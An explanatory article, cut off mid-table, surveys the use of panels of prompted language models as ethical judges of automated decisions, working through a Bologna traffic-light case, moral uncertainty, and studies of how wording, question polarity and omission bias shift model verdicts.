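# Panels of prompted language models as evaluators of ethical decisions in automated systems

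## What a panel of model judges is and where the idea comes from

A panel of model judges is a group of language models that evaluate the same decision on ethical grounds, together with a procedure that turns their separate answers into one result. The decision comes from other software, such as a traffic controller that holds a light at green, a triage tool that ranks patients, or an agent that books, buys or deletes things on someone's behalf. Researchers have published very few such panels, and much of what they know about them comes from small experiments or from related uses of language models.

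An *automated decision* is an action or allocation that a software system has chosen and that someone submits for ethical evaluation. A language model is a program that has learned from large quantities of text to write a reply to the text it receives, which is called its prompt. A *judge* is one model with one prompt that returns an opinion, or *verdict*, on a decision. The verdict may be a yes or no, a score or a probability, usually with a reason. The *panel* is all the judges whose verdicts on a decision count toward the result, and the *aggregation rule* is the procedure that combines those verdicts, such as a majority vote. A judge's only information about the decision is a *case description*, a text that sets out, from the system's data, what the system decided and whom the decision affects.

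In the full version of the idea, each judge also has a *normative position*, which is the ethical theory, set of criteria or stakeholder's viewpoint that its prompt tells it to evaluate from. A designer can use the same model for every judge and vary the position, or use a different model for each judge and rely on the differences between models. *Ethical Assessment in Smart City Decision-making* (Migliarini, Memon and Autili, 2025) describes a panel of four different models for city services. In its worked example, a traffic system in Bologna extends a green light for an ambulance of medium urgency, which makes a 71-year-old pedestrian with limited mobility wait 12 seconds longer to cross. The main ethical theories differ on even this small, ordinary decision.

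### Five normative positions

Designers mostly take the judges' positions from academic moral philosophy. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) treats consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics as the standard division. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) adds care ethics and social justice. Its system, AMULED, uses verdicts from a language model to train simulated robots and cars.

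Consequentialism rates an action by its results. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone it affects. At the Bologna crossing, a consequentialist judge would weigh twelve seconds of waiting and any added risk to the pedestrian against any benefit a patient gets from the faster trip.

Deontology asks whether rules and duties require, permit or forbid the action. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, use a lie that would save a life to show how this differs from utilitarianism. A utilitarian might tell the lie, while someone committed to a rule against lying might refuse. Many deontological theories also hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Deontology alone does not settle the Bologna case, because a duty to let emergency vehicles through supports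 the longer green light while a duty to protect pedestrians counts against it.

In virtue ethics, the standard is what a person of good character would do, someone benevolent, truthful and prudent. Traffic lights have no character to assess, so a judge applying virtue ethics has to imagine a considerate person in charge of the junction. Care ethics gives priority to relationships, context and the needs of particular people, so a judge applying it would probably begin with the pedestrian, who is old, walks slowly and is already at the kerb.

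Justice-based ethics concerns fairness, though designers mean different things by it. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a large set of moral test questions, defines justice as impartiality and desert: treating like cases alike and giving people what they deserve. Dubey and colleagues mean the justice of social structures, with the philosopher John Rawls as a main source. On the narrower reading, a judge assesses whether the system would have treated another pedestrian the same way. On the broader one, it assesses whether slow walkers across the city are regularly disadvantaged so that other people can move faster, which requires evidence from more than a single light change.

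### Moral uncertainty, and why designers use several positions

*Moral uncertainty* means not knowing which ethical theory is correct, rather than not knowing the facts. Even if the engineers in Bologna could measure exactly how much the delay harms the pedestrian and how much a patient gains, they might still disagree about whether the longer green light was acceptable, and further measurement would not settle it. A person who is morally uncertain can assign each theory a *credence*, a degree of belief from 0 to 1 that it is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers set the credences from their own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders.

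Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is right. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) cites a survey of the profession in which 32% favoured consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. It also adopts two arguments that Kyle Bogosian made in 2017 against building a single theory into a machine. The first is that engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about ethics will find it hard to cooperate on a machine that follows only one theory. The second is that when opinion is so divided, any one theory is unlikely to be right, and the decisions that follow from it are unlikely to be right either.

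The statistical argument is weaker in everyday cases, because the theories often agree. Breaking into a stranger's house, for example, is normally wrong under all of them. An evaluator with one theory goes wrong mainly where the theories disagree, so a panel might be worth using for those decisions.

Hendrycks and colleagues give further reasons for covering several theories. Different people support different theories, so choosing one is arbitrary. Some theories also have practical limits that others make up for. For example, a utilitarian may face a calculation too hard to carry out, where a rule or a virtue offers a workable shortcut. Theories can also help settle conflicts between commonsense intuitions, which are not always consistent even within one culture.

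Moral uncertainty is easily confused with pluralism, and the difference affects how one reads a divided panel. Someone who is morally uncertain in the strict sense may believe that exactly one theory is true without knowing which, while a pluralist believes that several theories each capture part of what matters. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) moves toward pluralism when it suggests that different theories might be correct in different situations, and Dubey and colleagues define moral uncertainty in nearly those terms. If uncertainty is the right picture, a two-to-two split reflects ignorance, and it is natural to weight the verdicts by credence in each theory. If pluralism is right, the split may reflect a real conflict between considerations that all count, and better information about which theory is true would not remove it.

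Some writers conclude, more cautiously, that a machine should not act alone where people have no consensus on what is ethical. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral choice, and that it gives up benefits such as the reduction in accidents that autonomous cars might bring. A panel allows a compromise in which the system keeps making decisions, but those that the judges disagree about or object to go to a human reviewer, a step known as *escalation*.

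### From machine ethics to model judges

Machine ethics is the study of how machines behave toward people and other machines, and how to build ones that behave acceptably. Work in the field on more than one ethical theory goes back at least to a 2005 symposium of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. A paper from that symposium, cited in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), was about implementing two "action-based" theories, which evaluate acts rather than character. In 2006 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen published MedEthEx, a prototype adviser on medical ethics. According to Takeshita and colleagues, it learned from principles that ethicists had proposed. By 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. It was not always clear which theory a machine embodied, and the two philosophers and one computer scientist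 who classified the papers never reached agreement on four of them.

Moral uncertainty came into the field from philosophy, mainly through the work of William MacAskill, who proposed a vote among ethical theories that takes account of the credence in each. Ecoffet and Lehman applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They trained agents in small grid worlds modelled on trolley problems, which are puzzles about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. They scored the agents' actions separately under each theory and gave theories with more credence more influence on what the agents did. Splitting credence between theories helped curb the extreme behaviour that commitment to one theory can produce.

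This work continues without language models. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that plans whole sequences of actions under several conflicting moral theories, and tests it on the question of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Daniel Shussett and Veljko Dubljević have proposed a model for smart cities, publicised by North Carolina State University (2025), that is based on the agent, the deed and the consequence. These correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and utilitarianism. The model expresses all three in a single logical notation for obligation and permission, and has no separate judges that could outvote one another.

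Formal systems like these take a lot of work to extend, because someone has to write each theory down as rules or scores for the new domain. Dubey and colleagues consider an exhaustive specification unfeasible in complex, changing environments. A language model offers a way around this problem because its input can be a plain-text description of a situation nobody anticipated.

Research on moral judgement in language models developed separately. Hendrycks and colleagues assembled more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality, and trained existing language models further on them (fine-tuning). They described the models' performance as low but promising. To keep the examples clear-cut, the researchers discarded scenarios on which their raters disagreed, so a high score would be weak evidence of how well a model would judge cases like the ambulance.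 In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million commonsense judgements to answer moral questions.

The field then grew quickly. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, 2 of them from 2020 and 34 from 2024. All but one ask models for verdicts. Only 13 test whether a model can shift its moral outlook on request, an ability that a panel with different normative positions depends on.

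Developers outside ethics had meanwhile begun to use language models as graders. A common way to train a system is to have people rate its outputs and then reward it for higher ratings. People are slow and costly, so a model can supply the ratings instead. Dubey and colleagues make this substitution in AMULED, arguing that human feedback is often unavailable or impractical when a system must decide in real time. Snoswell and colleagues note that checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one, which is a more general reason why grading by model can work. That reasoning is most convincing where the check has a definite result, as when a program either runs or crashes. Snoswell and colleagues also stress that moral questions on which reasonable people disagree often have no single correct answer. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that models that grade code or arithmetic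 well can also grade ethical decisions.

Takeshita and colleagues brought the two traditions together in 2023. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a language model far smaller than current chatbots, separately on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics questions from the Hendrycks collection, and combined the three models with equal credence in each theory. The combination answered 82.3% of short commonsense questions correctly, compared with 76.5% for the utilitarian model, 71.5% for the deontological model and 77.1% for the virtue-ethics model.

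The experiment does not prove that several theories are better than one. It measured accuracy against commonsense opinion, which the paper describes as fallible. Combining several imperfect classifiers also often raises accuracy, whatever they represent. And the utilitarian training data ranked situations by how pleasant they were for one person, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone's well-being.

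Three doctoral students in philosophy also compared the combined model with Delphi. The students' judgements matched the combined model in 14 of 16 cases and Delphi in 13. Two of the three thought neither model would help a non-expert think through a moral problem, since neither gave reasons.

Prompted models output reasons and need no separate training for each theory. In AMULED, Dubey and colleagues used one general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and prompted it once for each of the five positions. Migliarini, Memon and Autili instead used four models from different developers.

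### The Bologna case, stage by stage

The evaluator that Migliarini and colleagues propose runs alongside a city's automated services and checks individual decisions. Its input is a structured record, a file of labelled fields. For the Bologna junction, the record describes an ambulance of medium urgency, 14 seconds away, and a disabled pedestrian aged 71, who is 5 seconds away and crosses slowly. It also lists the decision, which is to extend the green light for the ambulance and delay the pedestrian by 12 seconds, and the traffic software's policy, which is labelled "performance optimized".

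The evaluator then turns the record into a short English paragraph, which serves as the case description. The paragraph keeps most of the facts, but the pedestrian's 5 seconds become "about to cross", and the policy label becomes a statement that the system puts performance ahead of precaution, which is less neutral. Neither the record nor the paragraph mentions a patient, so the judges have to guess how much the ambulance's time matters. The prompt asks whether the decision is ethically acceptable, lists four criteria (fairness, harm avoidance, respect for vulnerability and contextual proportionality), and requests a yes or no with a brief justification.

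| Judge | Verdict | Reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | The ambulance justifies a minor delay, and 12 seconds is proportionate |
| LLaMA-3 | No | Vulnerable pedestrians should never lose priority, and nobody has quantified the risk |
| Claude | Yes | The harm is minimal, provided that the pedestrian gets a warning |
| Gemma | No | Pedestrians come first except in a critical emergency |

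In the paper, a split of two yes and two no answers is called borderline acceptability. Claude's yes depends on a warning that the record does not mention, but it is still counted as an unconditional yes.

The analysis stage also finds that the judges diverge widely and that stability is low, because their answers change when the scenario is paraphrased. The decision agrees with the criteria only in part, since fairness and proportionality count in its favour and vulnerability counts against it. The evaluator then writes a second structured record, classing the decision as ambiguous and the risk as moderate, with disrespect for vulnerability as the main violation. It recommends a manual audit and proposes looking for another route that would not delay the pedestrian.

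Each judge returns one overall yes or no, and the paper does not explain how the evaluator turns these answers into a result for each criterion or how it arrives at "moderate" risk. The low stability is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that using several models makes the evaluation robust to the phrasing of prompts.

The publication is an extended abstract and offers little evidence. All the scenarios are synthetic. The authors report that the system effectively flags problematic decisions, but they give no accuracy figures or comparison with human judges. They describe the data and outcomes in the Bologna example as simulated, so it is unclear whether the four answers come from an actual run. In a separate study, *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE* (Migliarini, Memon and colleagues, 2025), the group compared 16 models with expert ethicists on 30 other scenarios, but did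 not include this evaluator.

The example also departs from the design it illustrates. According to the text, each model simulates a distinct normative stance, but the example shows a single prompt for all four, with the same criteria and no mention of any ethical theory. LLaMA-3's "never" resembles a deontologist's rule and GPT-4o's proportionate delay resembles a consequentialist's weighing, but the prompt included no instruction to reason in either way. Migliarini and colleagues assume that models reason differently because their training differs. On that assumption, the split at the Bologna crossing is a disagreement between four commercial and open models, and we can only guess which ethical theories it represents, if any.

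## Describing the decision and asking for a verdict

All four judges in the Bologna example read the same paragraph and answered the same question. An error or slanted phrase in that paragraph can affect every verdict, and adding more judges does not correct it.

Writing a case description means choosing which people to mention, which effects on them to include, which alternative actions to list, and how to describe the uncertainty in the numbers. The engineers who define the system's record decide which facts it contains, and whoever builds the step that converts the record into a description decides which of those facts reach the judges. Migliarini and colleagues do not explain whether a fixed template or a language model does the conversion.

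### The Bologna record and its prompt

| Record | Prompt | Possible effect on a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, medium urgency, arrival in 14.0 | "medium urgency (ETA 14s)" | Little, though the record gives no unit and the prompt adds seconds |
| Priority code "YELLOW" | Omitted | A judge might have read the code as a more serious call than "medium" suggests |
| Pedestrian, arrival in 5.0 | "about to cross" | The pedestrian seems to be at the kerb already, and nobody can compare the two arrival times |
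| Mobility "disabled", crossing speed "slow" | "limited mobility" | The judge has less reason to ask how long the crossing takes |
| Crossing delay of 12 | Delay of 12 seconds, "as a result" | Little |
| Policy "performance_optimized" | "The system prioritizes performance over precaution" | The system sounds careless before the judge reaches the question |
| Time, coordinates, software version | Omitted | Usually none, though the time of day might indicate how many other people are waiting |

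The arrival time could be the most important detail missing from the prompt. According to the record, the ambulance reaches the junction nine seconds after the pedestrian reaches the crossing. A slow walker who needed more than nine seconds to cross could still be in the road when the ambulance arrived. The longer green light would then protect the pedestrian as well as help the ambulance. A judge who sees only the prompt learns only that a vulnerable person has to wait. Even with the full record, a judge could not tell whether the pedestrian would still be in the road, because the record does not include the road's width.

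The sentence about precaution has the opposite fault. It adds the claim that the software gives up some safety, but the policy label "performance optimized" does not establish that. A judge that accepts the claim as fact could answer no for a reason unrelated to this light change.

The record itself also lacks alternatives, such as a shorter extension, and an estimate of how much time the ambulance would lose at a red light. Both arrival times are single figures with no margin of error. The evaluator ends by suggesting another route, although no judge received any information about routes.

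Personal attributes are harder to handle. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine language models faced dilemmas involving protected attributes. They found significant biases in every model, and stronger preferences for marginalised groups in the open-source ones. LLaMA-3 and Gemma, the two judges that answered no at the Bologna crossing, are also the only two with openly available weights. This fits the pattern, but two answers are far too few to confirm it. The pedestrian's age and disability should stay in the description because they are a large part of why the delay matters. A designer could run the case with and without them to measure how much they change the verdict.

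Testing each fact separately will not fully predict a verdict on the whole description. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two people was morally better, first describing each person by one act and then by two. The summed scores of the single acts explained 73% of the variation in the scores of the pairs. But when the totals were nearly equal, all ten models ranked a person with one extreme good deed and one minor wrong above a person with two minor good deeds. The models were judging people's characters rather than system decisions, but one dramatic detail in a case description might gain extra weight in the same way.

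### Picking out what matters

A tidy paragraph also picks out some of the morally relevant details for the judges. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call this pre-highlighting. People who write moral test cases usually keep the details that matter, choose loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", frame the story as a dilemma and leave out incidental details such as the weather and the furniture. Readers then assume that whatever remains is relevant. The Bologna prompt goes further by describing a vulnerable pedestrian and then listing "respect for vulnerability" among the criteria.

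Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much models depend on this help. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 12 short cases per experiment. For each case, a model listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points of importance among them, explained why each mattered, recommended an action and named further information that would help. Members of the public completed the same tasks. Other people, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then compared responses in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

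The first experiment used published cases, including the well-known story of Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that would save his wife. For the second, the researchers took unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and placed the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. In one story, a cat rescue volunteer visits a home to check whether it is suitable for a cat. The text mentions recent rain, a passing train and barking dogs, and also three thin children in worn-out clothes who try to hug the visitor.

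The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise preferences into scores. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. The human responses have a score of zero, so a score of 0.33 means that raters preferred the language model's response about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means about 41%. The table gives the statistically significant differences from the public.

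| Task | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o 0.33, o1 0.24, DeepSeek 0.17, Claude 0.14 | Claude −0.35, Gemini −0.21, DeepSeek −0.14 |
| Weighting the features | GPT-4o 0.28, o1 0.25, Claude 0.18 | Claude −0.34, Gemini −0.17 |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 0.18 | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 0.20 | None |
| Naming missing information | DeepSeek 0.22, Llama 0.20, GPT-4o 0.17, Gemini 0.16 | Gemini better than the public |

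No model did worse than the public on any task in the first experiment. In the second, three of the six models did worse at identifying what mattered, but not at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, and the raters did not significantly prefer their responses to the public's on any task. Either expertise gave no advantage on these cases or lay raters did not value it.

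The cause of the reversal is less certain. The new cases contained more clutter, but they also used plainer language and, unlike the published ones, could not have appeared in the models' training data. Most raters were North American in the first experiment and British in the second. GPT-4o both rewrote the new cases and was one of the models tested, which might help explain why it did not fall below the public. The comparison was demanding in one respect, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human responses to each case.

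All the cases concerned dilemmas between people, and the models are now old, but the results still suggest that a judge may do worse on a raw record than on a clean paragraph. A designer who first filters the record into a paragraph spares the judges this problem but must then decide what is relevant. To check those decisions, the designer could give a judge the full record, ask it to list the facts that matter, and compare its list with the paragraph.

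### Yes-or-no questions

The Bologna prompt calls for a yes or a no. Such answers are easy to count, but they can't include conditions, such as Claude's condition that the pedestrian be warned. They can also be affected by two biases that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared between language models and people in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder's first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The second study, with 490 participants, replicated this result. It also found that, unlike people, the models other than GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the phrasing of the question affected their decision even when the physical action stayed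 the same. The preprint lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

At the Bologna crossing, both biases would count against the traffic system. The question is whether the decision is acceptable, so a preference for the word "no" favours rejection. The system intervened by extending the light, so a preference for inaction also favours rejection. If the question were "Is this ethically unacceptable?", a judge that tends to answer "no" would approve the same decision.

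*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for such inconsistency with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model must say whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless someone objects, and the model must say whether to stop the friend. A model that consistently favors ending the deer's suffering should answer yes in the first version and no in the second. If it answers no both times, it accepts the default in each version, and the deer's suffering continues in the first but ends in the second.

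The share of pairs with two noes was 55% for Gemma-3-12B, 49% for Llama-3.1-8B and 45% for GPT-4o-mini. Larger models in the same families did better, with 30% for Gemma-3-27B and 11% for Llama-3.1-70B. Similarly, the share was 27% for Qwen3.5-9B and 17% for Qwen3.5-27B. Lee and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 (18%), DeepSeek Chat (22%), GLM-4.6 (25%), Grok 4.3 (12%) and GPT-4o (6%). Gemini 2.0 Flash gave two noes in only 6% of pairs but two yeses in 23%, so it was inconsistent in more than a quarter of them.

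These rates are probably higher than a designer would find in routine decisions. The researchers selected dilemmas on which prompts for different ethical theories produced different answers, and the average across the first eight models was 30% on that selection but about 17% on a random sample from the whole pool. The design also makes the cause hard to identify, because "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model that favours the word "no" gets the same score as one that favours doing nothing.

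### Scales, comparisons and probabilities

A rating scale lets a judge express degrees of acceptability. The most systematic recent evidence on scales comes from outside ethics. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and classify exam answers as correct or incorrect. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, gpt-oss 120b, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM-5.3.

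The rating experiments combined each model with three prompt lengths and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), which made 120 designs for each task. After conversion to a scale of 1 to 7, a design's average rating differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on average. But changing the scale alone could move a design's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, and changing the model could move it by up to 0.53. The scale from −3 to 3 led models to overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because zero reads as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced this error. A designer might choose a scale centred on zero for ethical acceptability, so this result is worth testing on moral cases.

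Accuracy on the exam answers averaged 96.5% across 60 designs. Prompt length hardly affected accuracy but changed the kind of mistake the model made. Wrong answers that the model accepted made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompts and 52.4% with the longest. Two panels could therefore be equally accurate even if one's errors are mostly approvals of bad decisions and the other's are mostly rejections of good ones.

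The choice of model affected these answers more than prompt length did, especially in difficult cases. On 47 ambiguous items, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for designs that differed only in prompt length. Vaugrante and Hagendorff derived the correct labels partly from agreement among the judges, so the accuracy figure may be too high. Design choices affected judgements of toxicity more than judgements of sentiment, and people agreed less about toxicity. Ethical verdicts may be at least as sensitive to design choices, but results from these tasks can't establish the size of the effect.

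The Bologna question asks whether the longer green light is acceptable, but a prompt could instead ask whether it is better than the normal cycle. The answer would only rank the two options, and both might be unacceptable. Comparisons are also sensitive to layout. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. They concluded that biases in how earlier studies presented the options had distorted the results. Zhang and colleagues randomised which person came first in every comparison, which at least stops a preference for one position from always helping the same option.

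A judge can also assign probabilities to several actions, for example 0.6 to the 12-second extension, 0.3 to a shorter one and 0.1 to the normal cycle. This shows how close the alternatives are. The judge can state the probabilities directly, or they can be estimated by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. The two methods may give different results. Repeated answers measure how consistent a model is, not how likely the action is to be right.

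### Reasons before or after the verdict

In the Bologna prompt, the verdict comes before the justification, so the judge's reasons may be only a defense of an answer it has already given.

Lee and colleagues tried several orders on their 218 pairs. When the eight models answered immediately, they were consistent across the two versions 64% of the time. Asking them to think step by step first raised this to 72%, and asking them to state a general moral principle first raised it to 68%. Consistency fell to 54% when the models gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 42% when they instead followed the tentative answer by imagining the situation with the default reversed.

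Reasoning first had mixed results. Step-by-step thinking cut the share of double noes from 30% to 14% but raised the share of double yeses from 6% to 14%. Stating a principle made Llama-3.1-8B much worse, raising its share of double noes from 49% to 90%.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a different result for exam answers. Lowering the judge models' reasoning effort, the amount of internal reasoning before a reply, affected neither their accuracy nor their leniency. The judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare another answer with it, which probably requires less reasoning than judging a moral dilemma.

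### How often wording changes a verdict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest test covered here of how wording affects moral verdicts. The test used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict.

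The surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail. The viewpoint edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. The persuasive cues were short additions such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". On a smaller set of 100 original posts, the researchers also changed the procedure. They either asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The first column shows how often three identical runs disagreed.

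| Model | Identical runs | Surface edit | New viewpoint | Persuasive cue | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 30 | 21 |

Surface edits made little difference beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, except perhaps for GPT-4.1. Changing the viewpoint clearly made a difference for all four models. The procedural changes often had effects of similar size even though they added no facts, so a panel's designers should settle on a procedure before comparing judges.

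A persuasive sentence could also backfire. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When the rewrite ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all posts, the persuasive cues changed only about 11% of verdicts, but this example shows that a single evaluative sentence, like the one about precaution in the Bologna prompt, can affect the verdict in a borderline case.

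Fewer verdicts would change if the panel could answer only yes or no. Across all 11 rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and 58% of those changes reversed whether the narrator was to blame, so about 7% of yes-or-no verdicts would have changed. The changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases, where a panel is most useful.

### A perturbation test

A designer can measure how sensitive a judge is to wording by changing the prompt while keeping the facts the same. A test for the Bologna case, drawing on these studies, could run as follows.

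1. Run the original prompt several times. Take the most common verdict as the baseline and record how often single runs differ from it.
2. Paraphrase the case description. A person should check that every fact and number is still there and that no evaluative language has crept in.
3. Reorder the material, for example by describing the pedestrian before the ambulance and reversing the four criteria.
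4. Swap the question's polarity from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". A consistent judge should now give the opposite word, so convert the answers before comparing them.
5. Reverse the default. Describe the longer green light as already scheduled and ask whether the system should cancel it. Together with step 4, this helps separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".
6. For each kind of change, divide the number of changed verdicts by the number of comparisons, and compare the result with the rate from step 1.

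Suppose a judge evaluates 50 decisions, each with four altered prompts, and 30 of the 200 verdicts (15%) differ from the baseline. If repeating the unchanged prompt gives a different verdict 5% of the time, the alterations probably account for about 10 of those 15 percentage points.

The designer should then repeat the count for the panel's combined result, because changes in individual verdicts may cancel out. Migliarini and colleagues claim that their panel benefits in this way despite the low stability in the Bologna example, but they do not report how many paraphrases they used or which judges changed their verdicts. With two judges on each side, one changed verdict turns the tie into a majority.

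## Giving each judge a normative position

A judge can give the same verdict under every rewording of a case without applying the ethical theory its prompt assigns. The Bologna prompt did not assign one. A designer who wants a panel to represent several normative positions has to write those positions into the prompts and check whether the models follow them.

### Six ways to make judges differ

| Method | What the designer controls | What the model decides |
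|---|---|---|
| Name a theory | The label | What the label means, including which version of the theory to apply |
| Describe its principles and decision factors | The considerations to weigh | Which consideration wins when two conflict |
| List criteria | The questions to answer | How the answers add up to a verdict |
| Show scored examples | The verdicts on known cases | The principle that carries over to new ones |
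| Assign a stakeholder's viewpoint | Whose interests come first | What that person would want, and how far to consider anyone else |
| Use different models with no position | The choice of models | The whole position |

A prompt can give a judge a normative position in one line by naming a theory, as in "Judge this decision as a utilitarian". The model then relies on what it learned about utilitarians in training, so two models may interpret the same prompt differently. Describing the theory in the prompt leaves less room for such differences. A description can also specify a position that has no standard name, such as a hospital's own ethics policy.

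Criteria are even more specific. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) includes a checklist that divides deontology into universalizability, duty, honesty, treating persons as ends, and human rights, with a guiding question for each. The universalizability question is whether an option makes a special exception for oneself, and whether the same standard would be acceptable from a disadvantaged position. In Bologna, a judge could check whether the engineers would accept the longer green light if they were the slow walkers. The judge would still have to decide how many questions a decision can fail before it becomes unacceptable.

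A judge can also be given criteria without an ethical theory. In *SEED-SET* (2026), which uses language models in place of people to test automated systems, a model picks test scenarios for a routing algorithm. It prioritizes long routes and routes with a high penalty, which rises near schools and pedestrian traffic. The model has little to interpret, but only because the researchers had already decided which quantities matter morally.

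With scored examples, the judge has to infer the principle. A designer might show it ten past light changes, each with a score, and ask it to score the eleventh. Several principles could fit the same ten scores, so nobody can be sure which one the model has inferred. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines description with examples by giving a driving model Confucian values as written principles and historical cases. That model chooses the car's actions rather than judging another's, but the technique would suit a judge too.

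A stakeholder's viewpoint is not an ethical theory. A judge that represents the pedestrian might object to every delay, however small, because its prompt contains no instruction to be fair to the patient. The Automated Parliament of Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler is an early design with assigned viewpoints. Each delegate represents a certain perspective and consists of three models, which generate, modify and evaluate responses.

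The last method depends on the models already having different outlooks. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) tests how far they differ by putting five classic dilemmas to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3.1, DeepSeek V3.1, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, without assigning a position. Seven of the eight would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one, and Mistral declined to choose. Six would not push a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the numbers are the same, and only Gemini would. All eight approved of Heinz stealing the drug for his wife. Asked to rank five moral concerns, all eight put care and fairness in the top two and purity last.

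The models disagreed more about whom to leave behind when a lifeboat has one person too many. Four chose an artist, three a grandmother and one a sailor. But most justified their choice the same way, by how useful each person would be for survival. A panel of models with no assigned positions may therefore split without representing different theories. These dilemmas are famous, and the models recognised them, so less familiar cases might produce more variety.

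### The AMULED prompt

Dubey and colleagues combine description, examples and a theory's name in AMULED, the system that trains simulated robots and cars on verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. Each request to the model contains a system prompt, some worked examples and a scenario. The system prompt describes five groups of theories, which Dubey and colleagues call moral clusters.

| Cluster | Key principle | Theories listed |
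|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Maximise overall good or well-being | Classical, preference and rule utilitarianism; ethical egoism; prioritarianism |
| Deontological | Act on universal moral laws | Kantian ethics; prima facie duties; rights-based ethics; divine command theory |
| Virtue | Cultivate virtuous traits | Aristotelian, neo-Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics |
| Care | Maintain and nurture relationships | Nel Noddings's care ethics; moral particularism; Ubuntu; feminist ethics |
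| Social justice | Create just social structures | Rawlsian justice; contractarianism; the capabilities approach; environmental ethics |

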